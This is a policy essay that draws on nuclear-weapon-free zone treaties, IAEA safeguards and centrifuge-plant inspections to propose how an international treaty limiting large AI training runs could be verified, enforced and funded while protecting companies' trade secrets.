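Inspectors who reach a data centre five days after a complaint will usually be in a building owned by a company that has signed no treaty. The company also has good reasons to keep them away from its computers, because the records that could prove its compliance are full of trade secrets. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with companies and industrial secrets for decades, and several of their arrangements would suit AI.

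### How a treaty between states binds a company

A state that joins a treaty accepts a duty under international law. It then passes a law that puts a matching duty on companies and punishes those that break it. How much that law achieves depends on what the state promised in the treaty.

Article 1 of Tlatelolco, in OPANAL's text, obliges each party to prevent the manufacture or possession of nuclear weapons in its territory by the party itself, by anyone acting for it "or in any other way". If a private company tried to build a bomb in Mexico for its own purposes, Mexico would have to stop it. Under Article 3 of Rarotonga, in the Centre for International Law's copy, each party promises only that it will not make or possess a device itself. Rarotonga also requires each party to prevent others from stationing or testing devices. Stationing includes storage, so the treaty would cover a privately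 built device once it existed, but probably not the work of building it.

An AI treaty would need wording like Tlatelolco's, because companies carry out nearly all large training runs. A government that promised only not to train large models itself would hardly have to change anything.

IAEA safeguards also reach companies through their governments. The Rarotonga and Pelindaba treaties apply them to nuclear activities in a party's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, whoever owns the plant. The company typically needs a licence, which requires it to keep accounts of its nuclear material. A national authority collects the accounts and sends them to the IAEA. The state and the IAEA negotiate a "facility attachment" for each plant, which sets out how safeguards will work there and how much inspection to expect. The company is not a party to the safeguards agreement,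 but it could lose its licence if it shut the inspectors out.

The system works only as well as the national authorities do. Tempus, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department in 1983, reports in *Progress in safeguards* that the agency carried out 1,840 inspections at 520 installations that year. But some governments sent their accounts in late, and many gave no figures for the uncertainty of the operators' measurements, so the IAEA had to use its own estimates.

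Most governments could not copy this system for AI yet, because they do not license training and so have no licence to withdraw. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests using access to chips instead. A government would let a company acquire a very large stock of advanced chips only if the company accepted oversight. This would work best on companies that still need more chips, which currently includes all the leading developers.

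Nuclear inspectors have dealt with private as well as government plants. Private companies run most of Japan's nuclear power stations, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, own a third of Urenco, the European enrichment company. Commercial plants are not always private, however. According to Hansard (1984), the record of the British parliament, Britain had designated its commercial centrifuge plants at Capenhurst for IAEA inspection, but the company that ran them belonged to the state. State-owned companies also run most of the reactors and enrichment plants in the three zones, so the best evidence about private operators comes from outside them.

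### Two hours' notice at the centrifuge plants

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate its isotopes. An enrichment plant pipes large numbers of centrifuges together into cascades, which stand in cascade halls. With different pipework, the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, much as the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. Inspectors therefore want to see inside the halls, but the owners would rather keep them out because a good centrifuge design is valuable to competitors and to any government that wants a bomb.

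Disagreements over access delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade. In November 1980 the countries with centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to resolve them. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) lists the participants as the United States, Japan, Australia and Urenco's three partner states (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands), along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate.

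The Urenco partners had trouble agreeing even with each other. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reconstructs the talks from government documents. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal with the inspectors over the Almelo plant.

In March 1983 the participants agreed on "limited-frequency unannounced access". For plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the industry's measure of enrichment capacity, it works as follows:

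1. Inspectors visit the areas outside the cascade halls 12 to 15 times a year. They check records, weigh and sample the uranium, and use seals and cameras.
2. They enter the cascade halls 4 to 12 times a year, mainly to look for signs of highly enriched uranium.
3. They may ask to enter during a routine inspection or arrive without any warning. In either case the operator must let them in within two hours.

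Two hours gives the operator time to cover sensitive equipment but probably not to rebuild the pipework and remove the evidence of forbidden production. Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that the project concluded this was the best solution for commercial plants in NPT states.

The participants also limited what inspectors could learn from their instruments. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, they chose a "go/no-go" test for use inside the halls. Swindle (1985) describes one such device, which measures gamma rays from a pipe to determine whether the uranium gas inside is more than 20% uranium-235, and whether such gas has been there in the past 24 hours. The inspector does not need to know how the centrifuges work.

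The project left a large gap because the agreed method had no specific measure to detect an operator bringing in undeclared uranium and turning it into extra reactor fuel. Boyer and colleagues write that the IAEA did not address the problem in earnest until April 2005.

Data centres could use a similar arrangement, with regular checks outside the computer halls and a few short-notice visits inside. But the visits would often miss a training run. Boyer and colleagues give a formula for the chance that at least one random visit coincides with forbidden activity. For a 29-day run and twelve visits a year, it gives:

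1 − (1 − 29/365)^12 ≈ 63%

With four visits, the chance that one coincides with the training run is 28%. For a developer with a million H100s, whose run lasts less than three days, the chance is only about 9% with twelve visits. Even if a visit did coincide with the run, the inspectors might not recognise it.

Boyer and colleagues propose a better method that also suits AI. The operator enters a declaration into a tamper-resistant "mailbox" computer every day and keeps each uranium cylinder on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at random, open the mailbox and compare the day's entries with the cylinders. In one set of calculations for a 1,000-tonne plant, inspectors could make six visits a year if the operator held cylinders for 32 days, or eighteen if it held them for 11.

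An AI developer could similarly put hashes of its training records in a mailbox every day and keep the records themselves until the holding period ended. More frequent inspections would let it delete large files sooner. The records would stay in the developer's building, and inspectors would see only the ones they selected.

### The screens at Resende

When IAEA inspectors visited Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, in April 2004, Brazil did not let them see many of the centrifuge components. Arms Control Today reports that they could only stay near the plant and monitor the uranium going in and out.

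Brazil argued that its centrifuges were new and commercially valuable. According to Arms Control Today's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, the design used two magnetic bearings instead of one, and Brazil reportedly worried that it would not have time to cover them before a short-notice visit. The NPT gave Brazil some legal support because it requires safeguards to avoid "hampering the economic and technological development of the parties", which NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions* quotes in its account of the dispute. The IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges to make sure nobody was diverting uranium to weapons.

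Brazil and the IAEA compromised in stages. On 19 October, Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels. IAEA technicians returned on 16–18 November to verify the plant's design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. The IAEA then accepted an inspection plan, which Arms Control Today's *Brazil IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) describes as the end of the dispute. Brazil could keep the bearings in the plant's first module covered.

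The compromise made technical sense. The IAEA's 2019 guidance, *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, explains what inspectors look for in a cascade hall: undeclared places where uranium could enter or leave, undocumented pipes, and changes to the declared pipework. Inspectors can find all of these by examining the pipes and valves, and they would learn almost nothing about where the uranium goes from seeing a bearing.

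The guidance nevertheless treats covers as a last resort and advises designers to plan inspection routes that avoid secret equipment but still show the necessary piping. Sensitive drawings can stay at the plant in a store that both the state and the IAEA have sealed. A state may also ask the IAEA to treat a secret step as a separate accounting area, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out without studying the step itself. These measures are easier to arrange before construction, which is a reason to plan for inspections in the AI data centres that companies are building now.

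Some observers doubted Brazil's explanation. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that Brazil was more likely hiding the origin of its centrifuges. In 1996 Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling designs to Iraq. The Wisconsin Project saw evidence that Schaab and other experts had also helped Brazil.

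Even if this was true, the screens were not hiding a bomb programme. AI developers may also have embarrassing secrets unrelated to a compute limit, such as training data they copied without permission. Inspectors could let developers hide such material as long as the inspection could still establish whether the limit was kept. This is harder when the secret is also the evidence inspectors need, as when only the training code shows whether two jobs were parts of one run.

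### What inspectors may repeat

The zone treaties rely mostly on rules about disclosure, which apply after an official or inspector has already learned something.

| Clause | Who must keep the secret | What it covers | Who can relax or set the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco, Article 11(6) | OPANAL's Secretary General and staff | Industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn at work | The article names nobody |
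| Tlatelolco, Article 14(3) | Anyone to whom a party addresses its reports | Information in the reports | The party that supplied it |
| Rarotonga, Annex 4(5) | The three special inspectors | Whatever the Consultative Committee specifies | The Consultative Committee |
| Pelindaba, Annex II(4) | Anyone to whom a party addresses its reports | Information the party supplies, including the IAEA's conclusions | The party that supplied it |

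Tlatelolco's Article 11(6) is the only one of these clauses to mention industrial secrets. Rarotonga's is the most flexible, but the committee would have to write the rules during a dispute, when the two sides trust each other least. The committee's instructions must also respect the accused party's other international commitments, which would help Australia protect American submarine secrets but might not help a company protect its own. Pelindaba's complaints procedure partly fills the gap by requiring AFCONE to state any confidentiality requirements when it asks the IAEA for an inspection, according to the Centre for International Law's copy.

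None of the clauses gives a company any rights. Where consent can lift the secrecy, only the government's consent counts. Rarotonga also gives special inspectors immunity from legal proceedings for what they do, say and write for the inspection, so a company could not easily sue an inspector over a leaked design. An AI treaty would also need this immunity to protect inspectors from harassment, but it should then give companies another remedy, such as compensation from the inspectorate.

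Inspection reports could also reveal a developer's secrets. Rarotonga's inspectors submit their evidence with their conclusions, and the committee then reports "fully" to the whole Pacific Islands Forum. Under an AI treaty, the readers of such reports would include the governments of the developer's main competitors. Sending the conclusions to every party but keeping the evidence with a small technical staff would be safer. This approach is consistent with the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" (UK government, 2024).

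Disclosure rules alone are probably too weak for AI. A centrifuge is hard to copy even for someone who has seen it, because it needs special materials and precise manufacturing. A useful training method may fit in a few sentences, and an inspector who later joins a competitor would still know it. An AI inspectorate should therefore try to keep its inspectors from learning secrets at all.

### Measuring a submarine from outside

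Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let inspectors find out what they need to know. In a January 2026 collection by Kwong and colleagues, Sébastien Philippe describes a good example, a way to confirm that Australia's and Brazil's planned submarines carry no nuclear weapons.

Looking at a missile or torpedo is not enough, since a nuclear one can look the same as a conventional one. But every nuclear weapon contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which constantly emits neutrons and gamma rays. Philippe proposes measuring this radiation in a series of steps:

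1. The operator measures the normal background radiation before the inspection.
2. In port or dry dock, inspectors place detectors above the open missile hatches and along the hull near the torpedo rooms.
3. If they need more certainty, they enter the weapons compartment with detectors that the operator has approved. The operator covers other equipment with curtains, and both sides can rehearse on a mock-up.
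4. Inspectors compare the readings with the background. In many cases this takes only minutes.

The submarine's reactor also emits radiation, but heavy shielding should keep it below the natural background outside the hull. If the operator still fears that the readings will reveal something about the reactor, the crew can take the weapons off the submarine for measurement. Under the US-Russian treaty New START, inspectors used neutron detectors in a similar way to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. The detectors can also be limited to the energies that matter for plutonium, enriched uranium and explosives.

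An honest operator risks little by agreeing to this test, because a conventional weapon gives off no such radiation. The readings would reveal warhead secrets only if a warhead were present, in which case the state would already have broken the treaty. The method depends on cooperation, but Philippe argues that a refusal would itself raise suspicion.

### Looking for a yes-or-no test for AI

AI has no known signal that is both as specific as this radiation and as harmless to reveal. A training run produces a recognisable pattern of power use, but developers are normally allowed to train some models, so the pattern does not prove a breach. It may also give away secrets, because a detailed power trace can contain clues about a model's size and design.

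The gamma test in the centrifuge halls is a closer comparison than the submarine. An enrichment plant always contains uranium, just as a data centre is always computing something, and the test only has to show whether the enrichment is above a set limit. An AI equivalent would have to show whether the chips had taken part in a single run above 10^26 FLOP. No instrument can measure this directly, because the total builds up over weeks across thousands of chips and depends on which jobs count as one run.

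*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a proposed simple test for chips that are supposed to be idle. An auditor sends computing puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The test shows whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing, so it is roughly as harmless as Philippe's. An auditor could use it to check that a developer had switched off a cluster during a pause.

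A sealed power meter could do something similar by reporting only whether a site had stayed below an agreed limit, but the limit would have to be very low. At 50% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes only about 13% of the chip-hours available from 100,000 H100s over six months, so a site of that size would have to stay below that share for power readings alone to rule out the run. Few developers would accept such a limit, so inspectors also need ways to check busy chips without learning developers' secrets.

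### What an AI developer has to protect

Baker and colleagues list a model's parameters (its weights), algorithms and data among the AI industry's most sensitive information. Companies that rent out chips must also protect their customers' work. Inspectors checking a compute limit need much less than full access to any of these.

| Secret | What could go wrong | What inspectors could receive instead |
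|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with a copy can run the model | Hashes, and the result of re-running sample segments |
| Training code | Competitors learn methods that took years to develop | Confirmation that the code reproduces the recorded results |
| Training data | Leaks of personal, licensed or specially made material | Hashes, token counts, and checks by software on random samples |
| Customers' work | The provider breaks its contracts or privacy law | The number of chip-hours, the dates and a job number |

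Re-running training segments is the hardest of these checks to arrange, because the computer that does it must hold the real weights, code and data. A government would not trust results from a developer's own computer, and the developer would not send its model to a computer in a rival country.

Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" that each side protects against the other. The inspectorate supplies, secures and operates the chips, so it can trust the results. The developer's side controls the surrounding room. It watches the operators, checks what appears on their screens, and searches people for storage devices as they leave. It also controls every cable and may need to line the room with metal to block radio signals. Only an agreed amount of information may leave.

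Inspections can reveal very little information. If inspectors check 150 segments and learn only whether each one passed, the answers total 150 bits. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, contains about 6.5 trillion bits. The answers are far too small to contain the model, but a cleverly designed test could still reveal a valuable fact, such as whether the developer uses a particular method. The two sides should therefore agree on the tests in advance. Failed segments need a separate procedure, because the inspectors will want to know why they failed and the developer will want to explain without revealing its code.

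Monitoring devices raise a similar worry because a power sensor or network tap from a rival government might contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design. The developer could scan the devices and take some apart, while inspectors checked others for tampering. Cutting the devices off from the internet would make it harder to send out secrets or to disable many chips at once. Network taps are useful only if the traffic between chips is unencrypted or the developer shares the key, so inspectors would be asking developers to weaken one of their defences against spies.

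Those defences may not be strong to begin with. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. When Haydn Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024, no company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies have had two years to improve since then, but a developer that objects to inspections on security grounds should still have to show that inspections would add noticeably to the risks it already accepts.

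### Rented chips and foreign customers

Suppose a French developer rents chips from an American company whose data centre is in Norway. Under the formula in the safeguards annexes, Norway is responsible because the chips are in its territory, and France has jurisdiction over the developer. The United States may have some jurisdiction over the chips' owner. In the annexes, "control" means control by the state, so a foreign subsidiary's activity would not automatically count as under the control of the parent company's government.

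Nuclear inspectors rarely face this problem, because a reactor stays in one country and its operator is normally there too. With AI, each of the three governments might assume that another was reporting the run, or all three might report it and the inspectorate would count it three times.

The governments could sensibly divide the duty according to what each can find out. Norway could report the chips and the hours each customer used, and France could report what the developer trained. The United States could require the chip owner to cooperate with both. The reports would need a shared job number so that the inspectorate could match them, as the IAEA matches one country's shipments of uranium with another's receipts. Such matching is difficult in practice. Tempus complained that states had only partly adopted the standard way of reporting international transfers, which made the two sides'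 figures hard to reconcile.

This division would also protect ordinary customers. A cloud company may be unable to see what its customers compute, and a hospital or bank would object if it could. The inspectorate needs the names only of customers with very large jobs. A rule might apply to customers that used more than a million H100-hours in three months. At 40% utilisation, a million H100-hours is about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, one seventh of the European threshold, and at 2 dollars an hour it would cost about 2 million dollars. Providers would still have to compare their lists to catch customers that split their work between providers.

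The United States has considered part of such a system. Belfield's paper describes requirements that American companies tell their government about large data centres, very large training runs and big computing jobs for foreign customers. It proposes adding continuous, anonymised usage reports for auditors, and later physical inspections to check those reports. But in January 2025 the president revoked the main executive order behind the requirements. A treaty could give other governments more confidence that such rules would last.

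Local law could also obstruct inspections. Inspectors under the Treaty of Rarotonga must work "with due respect for the laws" of the accused party. This is reasonable, but it might let a government use a privacy or secrecy law to block access. An AI treaty should require parties to change any law that prevents an agreed check.

### Auditors and employees

A national auditor could examine records that a developer would never show to a foreign inspector. Illinois will provide some experience of this from 2028, when annual independent audits of large AI developers begin under a new state law. The law is the first in the United States to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is mainly about safety practices, so an auditor would not necessarily check a developer's total compute, but could if the state or a treaty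 added that task.

The auditor could then send foreign governments only a conclusion. Annex 2 of the Treaty of Rarotonga is a precedent, since it entitles any party to ask another for the overall conclusions of the latest IAEA report on inspections in its territory. But China might not trust an American auditor whom an American developer had chosen and paid. It would help if the international inspectorate approved the auditors and selected some of the records for them to check.

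Employees know things that auditors and sensors cannot easily detect. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes that would let staff make narrowly scoped reports of violations to inspectors without going public. Employees could read some of their company's declarations in confidence so that they could recognise false ones. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, and if everybody attends, an employer cannot tell who has reported something. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could encourage people to come forward.

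The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the rest. With 200 people, the chance of at least one report is 87%, but with 20 it is 18%. In reality the chances are not independent, because a government or company would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of staff a project needs, although people may still have to build data centres and oversee the work.

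Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody intends to report one, because a group may struggle to tell the same false story. Inspectors could protect trade secrets by limiting their questions to an agreed list. They might ask an engineer when a cluster was running and who used it, but not how the model works. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for this purpose, since governments could easily abuse them.

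Employees who are unsure what they may tell an inspector will probably say nothing. A treaty could list facts that staff may always disclose, such as the dates, sites and approximate size of training runs, and require each party to make that permission override employment contracts. The list should exclude model weights, code and customer data, so that employees could report a hidden run without revealing how it worked.

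## Who is bound, who inspects and who rules on a breach

Evidence from an inspector or an employee has little effect until someone with authority rules on it. In the three nuclear-weapon-free zones, the IAEA does most of the inspecting, but the governments in each region rule on breaches, which keeps the decision with the states that a breach would endanger most.

The table shows what happens after the inspectors report. It is based on OPANAL's amended text of Tlatelolco, the Centre for International Law's copies of the two later treaties, and the Pelindaba annexes published by AfricanLII (1996), an online library of African law.

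| | Tlatelolco | Rarotonga | Pelindaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rules on a breach | General Conference of all 33 parties | Consultative Committee of all 13 parties | AFCONE's 12 members |
| Majority | Two thirds of those voting | Consensus or, failing that, two thirds of those voting | Left to AFCONE's own rules |
| Next step in the region | Recommendations to the state | Meeting of the Pacific Islands Forum | Special meeting of all parties, which may make recommendations |
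| Referral to the UN | Direct, if the breach might endanger peace | None mentioned | Through the African Union |
| Notice to withdraw | 3 months | 12 months, and only after another party's serious violation | 12 months |

### The bodies that judge

Tlatelolco's General Conference meets every two years and can hold special sessions. It elects the five members of OPANAL's Council for four years, and a member normally can't serve two terms in a row. Three votes are enough to send the IAEA a request for an inspection. A ruling on a breach needs much wider support, 22 votes if all 33 parties take part. (The two-thirds rule almost certainly covers these rulings, although the amended text still refers to the article on breaches by its old number.)

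The twelve members of the African Commission on Nuclear Energy (AFCONE) judge complaints on behalf of the 43 parties to the Treaty of Pelindaba. The parties elect the members for three years and must choose some states with advanced nuclear programmes. Those states understand the technology but are also the most likely to face a complaint. South Africa, which hosts AFCONE in Pretoria, won a seat in both 2010 and 2014. The treaty doesn't say whether an accused member must stand aside. An AI agreement should settle this in its text, because the governments with the most expertise will also have the most chips, which makes them the most likely to be accused.

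Rarotonga has no standing agency. The secretariat of the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political organisation, does the administrative work.

Argentina and Brazil also have ABACC, an inspectorate they founded in 1991 after years of nuclear rivalry. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, and the IAEA inspects plants in both countries alongside them. Each government appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission, so neither can outvote the other. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or end it. The Treaty of Tlatelolco doesn't mention ABACC, but OPANAL wrote in 2025 that ABACC can count as part of the treaty's control system.

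### Late starts and unpaid budgets

Pelindaba took effect in July 2009. The African Union Commission's *Activities of the African Commission on Nuclear Energy* (2015) shows how long AFCONE then took to start work:

- In November 2010 the parties elected its first members.
- In May 2011 it held its first session.
- In February 2012 the African Union finished recruiting its executive secretary.
- In November 2012 the parties adopted its structure, work programme and budget.
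- In November 2013 it was still discussing a draft form for the annual reports.
- In May 2014 the parties noted that only 26.04% of its budget was covered.

At that last meeting, the parties also welcomed AFCONE's finding that all their activities fully complied with the treaty's non-proliferation duties. AFCONE probably relied heavily on the IAEA for this finding, because it had no agreed reporting form six months earlier and had about a quarter of its money.

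The Pacific zone was slower still. According to the Pacific Islands Forum's *Memorandum on activities relating to the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (2015), nobody had yet convened the Consultative Committee, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect. The Forum's *Pacific To Host Its First Rarotonga Treaty States Parties Meeting* (2020), published on 14 December, announced that the parties would hold their first formal meeting the next day. In June 2026 they were preparing the second, according to PINA.

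OPANAL is the most established of the three bodies, but it told the UN in 2025 that it still had no permanent headquarters and that tight budgets limited its work. It asked the UN to create a fund and a liaison office for the zones, and suggested that the IAEA train their staff. *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026), which draws on consultations with representatives of every zone, also reports institutional and capacity constraints. Samuel used to be AFCONE's special envoy, so this is partly an insider's view.

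The zones can survive a regional body running out of money because the IAEA keeps inspecting. An AI agreement would have no second inspectorate to fall back on. If members paid late and its inspectorate had to switch off its meters for a month, nobody could measure that month's computing afterwards.

A charge on chips would be a more reliable source of funding than government contributions. At a rental price of 2 dollars an hour, a 0.1% charge comes to about 17.50 dollars per chip per year, or about 275 million dollars for the 15.7 million chips whose owners Epoch AI has traced. That seems about the right amount, given that the IAEA spends roughly 150 million euros a year from its regular budget on safeguards.

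### What follows a finding

Under Article 21 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the General Conference notifies a state of its failure to comply and recommends what the state should do. If the conference thinks the violation might endanger peace and security, it reports to the UN Security Council, the UN General Assembly and the Organization of American States at the same time. It also informs the IAEA.

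Pelindaba has an extra stage, in which all the parties meet after AFCONE finds a breach. They may make recommendations to the state in breach and to the Organization of African Unity, which the African Union replaced in 2002. The African Union may then refer the matter to the Security Council.

The Treaty of Rarotonga's procedure for handling an alleged breach ends with a meeting of the Pacific Islands Forum. The Forum's 2015 memorandum describes this meeting as a political sanction, because a government in breach would endanger both the treaty and its own other aims in the region. That risk could matter a good deal to Australia, which wants influence there, but much less to a government that had already decided it needed nuclear weapons.

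None of the three treaties sets an automatic penalty. A state found in breach loses its vote, pays a fine or forfeits its nuclear imports only if other governments decide to act.

The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but its speed depends on politics. After the IAEA reported North Korea in April 1993, the Council asked the country to reconsider leaving the NPT. It imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. It sanctioned Iran about ten months after the IAEA's report in February 2006. A developer could finish many forbidden training runs in ten months.

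Referral to the UN Security Council would be almost useless against the two countries that matter most for AI, since the United States and China can each veto any sanctions resolution. An AI agreement therefore needs consequences that don't depend on the Council. For example, members could agree in advance that a state that refuses inspectors gets no new chips until it admits them. But a mistaken ruling would do immediate damage, so the accused state would need a quick way to appeal.

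The zone treaties offer some precedent for an appeal. Pelindaba lets parties take disputes over the treaty's meaning to an arbitration panel or the International Court of Justice, and Tlatelolco lets them go to the court if both sides consent. A standing panel would suit AI better, because governments will probably argue often about whether two computing jobs belong to one training run.

### Changing the rules and leaving

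Compute thresholds will need regular revision as algorithms improve, and the zone treaties are hard to amend. Under Rarotonga, the committee must agree on an amendment by consensus and every party must then accept it. Pelindaba is more flexible, since two thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, and it binds everyone once a majority has ratified it, including states that opposed it. But ratification could still take years, so negotiators might do better to let a technical body adjust the threshold within limits set by the treaty.

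The treaties allow withdrawal for different reasons. Tlatelolco lets a state leave if it thinks circumstances connected with the treaty affect its supreme interests, or the peace and security of any party. Pelindaba requires "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised the state's supreme interests, and the state must describe them. Under both treaties, the departing state decides for itself whether its reasons qualify. Under Rarotonga, a party may leave only if another party has violated an essential provision or the spirit of the treaty.

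Rarotonga's rule would probably be too strict for AI. If a country outside the agreement trained a much more powerful model, the members could not respond, even though none of them had done anything wrong. Article 29 of Tlatelolco deals with the same danger in a more measured way. If a new nuclear power emerged after the treaty took effect for the whole region, some parties could ask to suspend the treaty until that power promised to respect the zone. Only states that had kept the original condition about nuclear powers, instead of waiving it to join early, had this right.

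A notice period is useful only if inspections continue until it ends. North Korea gave three months' notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice. An AI agreement should restart the full notice period whenever a state renews its notice, and should keep meters and inspectors in place throughout. A twelve-month notice period would outlast a six-month pause, so for a pause that short it would be simpler to have no right of withdrawal.

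### Promises from outside powers

The countries in a zone promise to remain without nuclear weapons, but their safety also depends on countries outside it. Each treaty therefore has protocols, which are separate agreements for those outside countries. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT can promise to respect the zone, and countries with territories inside it can apply the treaty's main rules there.

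| Protocol | Promise | Ratified by | Not ratified by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco I | Keep nuclear weapons out of territories in the zone | United States, Britain, France, Netherlands | |
| Tlatelolco II | Respect the zone and not use or threaten nuclear weapons against its parties | All five nuclear powers | |
| Rarotonga 1 | Apply the main rules in Pacific territories | Britain, France | United States |
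| Rarotonga 2 and 3 | No nuclear attacks or threats against parties, no tests in the zone | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States |
| Pelindaba I and II | The same for Africa | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States |
| Pelindaba III | Apply the main rules in African territories | France | Spain |

The Tlatelolco entries come from Samuel and colleagues, the Rarotonga entries from the Forum's 2015 memorandum, and the Pelindaba record from NTI. The US president sent Pelindaba's first two protocols to the Senate in May 2011, and NTI still lists their ratification as pending.

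Outside powers tend to accept these promises when doing so requires little change. The State Department's analysis in the U.S. Senate's *Protocols I and II to the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty* (2011) assured senators that ratification would require no change in American law, policy or practice. It also proposed that the U.S. promise not to use nuclear weapons cover only parties that belonged to the NPT as non-nuclear states and were keeping their non-proliferation obligations. The United States would decide for itself whether a state was complying, and a state that wasn't could lose the promise, which is about as close as the zones come to a penalty.

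Some nuclear powers have also weakened promises they ratified. According to OPANAL, the United States, Britain and Russia attached statements to Tlatelolco's protocols about what they might do if a party committed aggression with a nuclear power's support. France and Russia don't accept the treaty's full area of application. OPANAL has proposed new wording to all four, but they say they don't expect to change their statements.

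Of the three treaties, only Pelindaba allows complaints against an outside power, and only if that power has joined the third protocol. France is currently the only state that has, so a party couldn't use the procedure against the United States, Russia, China or Britain. Article 2 limits the treaty and its protocols to territory in the zone unless otherwise specified, so inspectors could visit the French island of Réunion but not a weapons laboratory near Paris.

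Territorial disputes can leave further gaps. The island of Diego Garcia, which hosts a large American base, appears on Pelindaba's map of the zone. Mauritius claimed the island, but Britain controlled it and rejected any obligation there. The State Department concluded that neither the treaty nor its protocols applied to American operations on the island. An AI treaty should specify who is responsible for a foreign government's data centre on leased land.

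### A group of states without leading developers

Suppose twenty African and Latin American countries agree to prohibit training runs above 10^26 FLOP in their territory. None of them has a leading developer, but foreign companies may want their land and electricity. The agreement would closely resemble a nuclear-weapon-free zone, because its members would renounce something they don't have, check on one another and ask stronger countries to respect the ban.

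The main benefit would be closing a loophole before anyone used it. If the United States later restricted large runs, a developer might otherwise look for a more permissive country. Samuel and colleagues argue that nuclear zones reduce risk in a similar way, by ruling out options before they become part of a region's security planning. Acting early is also easier politically, because once a data centre pays taxes and employs local people, its host has reasons to protect it.

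Verification would be fairly manageable. Most of the members' chips would be imported, so customs records could supply the initial inventory, and inspectors would have few large sites to visit. A regional body could receive the declarations and hire approved auditors to inspect, much as the nuclear-weapon-free zones use the IAEA. The arrangement would also give governments practice with complaints and inspections before a great-power agreement depended on them.

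But such a group would hardly slow AI development, since the leading developers could keep training in Texas or Beijing. Its members would also remain exposed to models trained elsewhere, just as members of a nuclear-weapon-free zone remain within range of foreign missiles.

Protocols could help with part of this. The United States and China could promise that their companies would not do forbidden training runs in member countries, and could let inspectors see the relevant records at company headquarters. That would go further than Pelindaba's protocols. A promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on members would be closer to the promises not to use nuclear weapons against zone members, but much harder to check because attackers can hide who they are.

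Members would also risk losing investment to neighbours that stayed out. Letting states join one at a time, as the Treaty of Tlatelolco does, would allow a few willing governments to start, but it wouldn't remove this risk.

### An agreement that includes the United States and China

An agreement between the two leading AI powers would look much less like a zone, because both countries already have the chips and models they would be restricting, and each would mainly want evidence about the other. ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, is a better regional model. The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres, while an international agency kept its own records and reported to everyone else.

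Argentina and Brazil had already begun to trust each other before they founded ABACC, and neither had a bomb, which limits what we can conclude from their example. But American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988, during the Cold War. Governments therefore don't have to be friendly to inspect each other, though both must want the agreement more than they fear the visits.

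An American-Chinese agreement could restrain most of the largest training runs, which a group of smaller states could not, but it would still need other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought an American-Chinese agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere would last until the next competitor caught up, probably in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that regional groups could help by keeping restricted work from moving abroad.

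### Proposed agencies for AI

Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper on domestic regulation and an IAEA for AI proposes an International AI Agency that would build on national regulators. The agency would set common standards and check whether each country's regulation of advanced AI met them. Countries without an approved regulatory system could not import advanced chips. This import ban would be a material penalty for non-compliance, which the zone treaties lack.

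Most countries have to import advanced chips, but China makes some of its own, and the United States is home to the main designers. Losing access to imports would therefore put little pressure on the United States and only limited pressure on China. Belfield's scheme seems more likely to bring other countries into an agreement than to make the United States and China keep to one.

The NPT requires safeguards only from countries without nuclear weapons, so the IAEA does most of its inspecting there. An AI agency that copied this model would mostly inspect countries with few chips. It would also need to start faster than the IAEA, which was forty years old when it approved the Additional Protocol. Supporters can fairly reply that an AI agency could begin with the chip-sales and cloud records that companies already keep.

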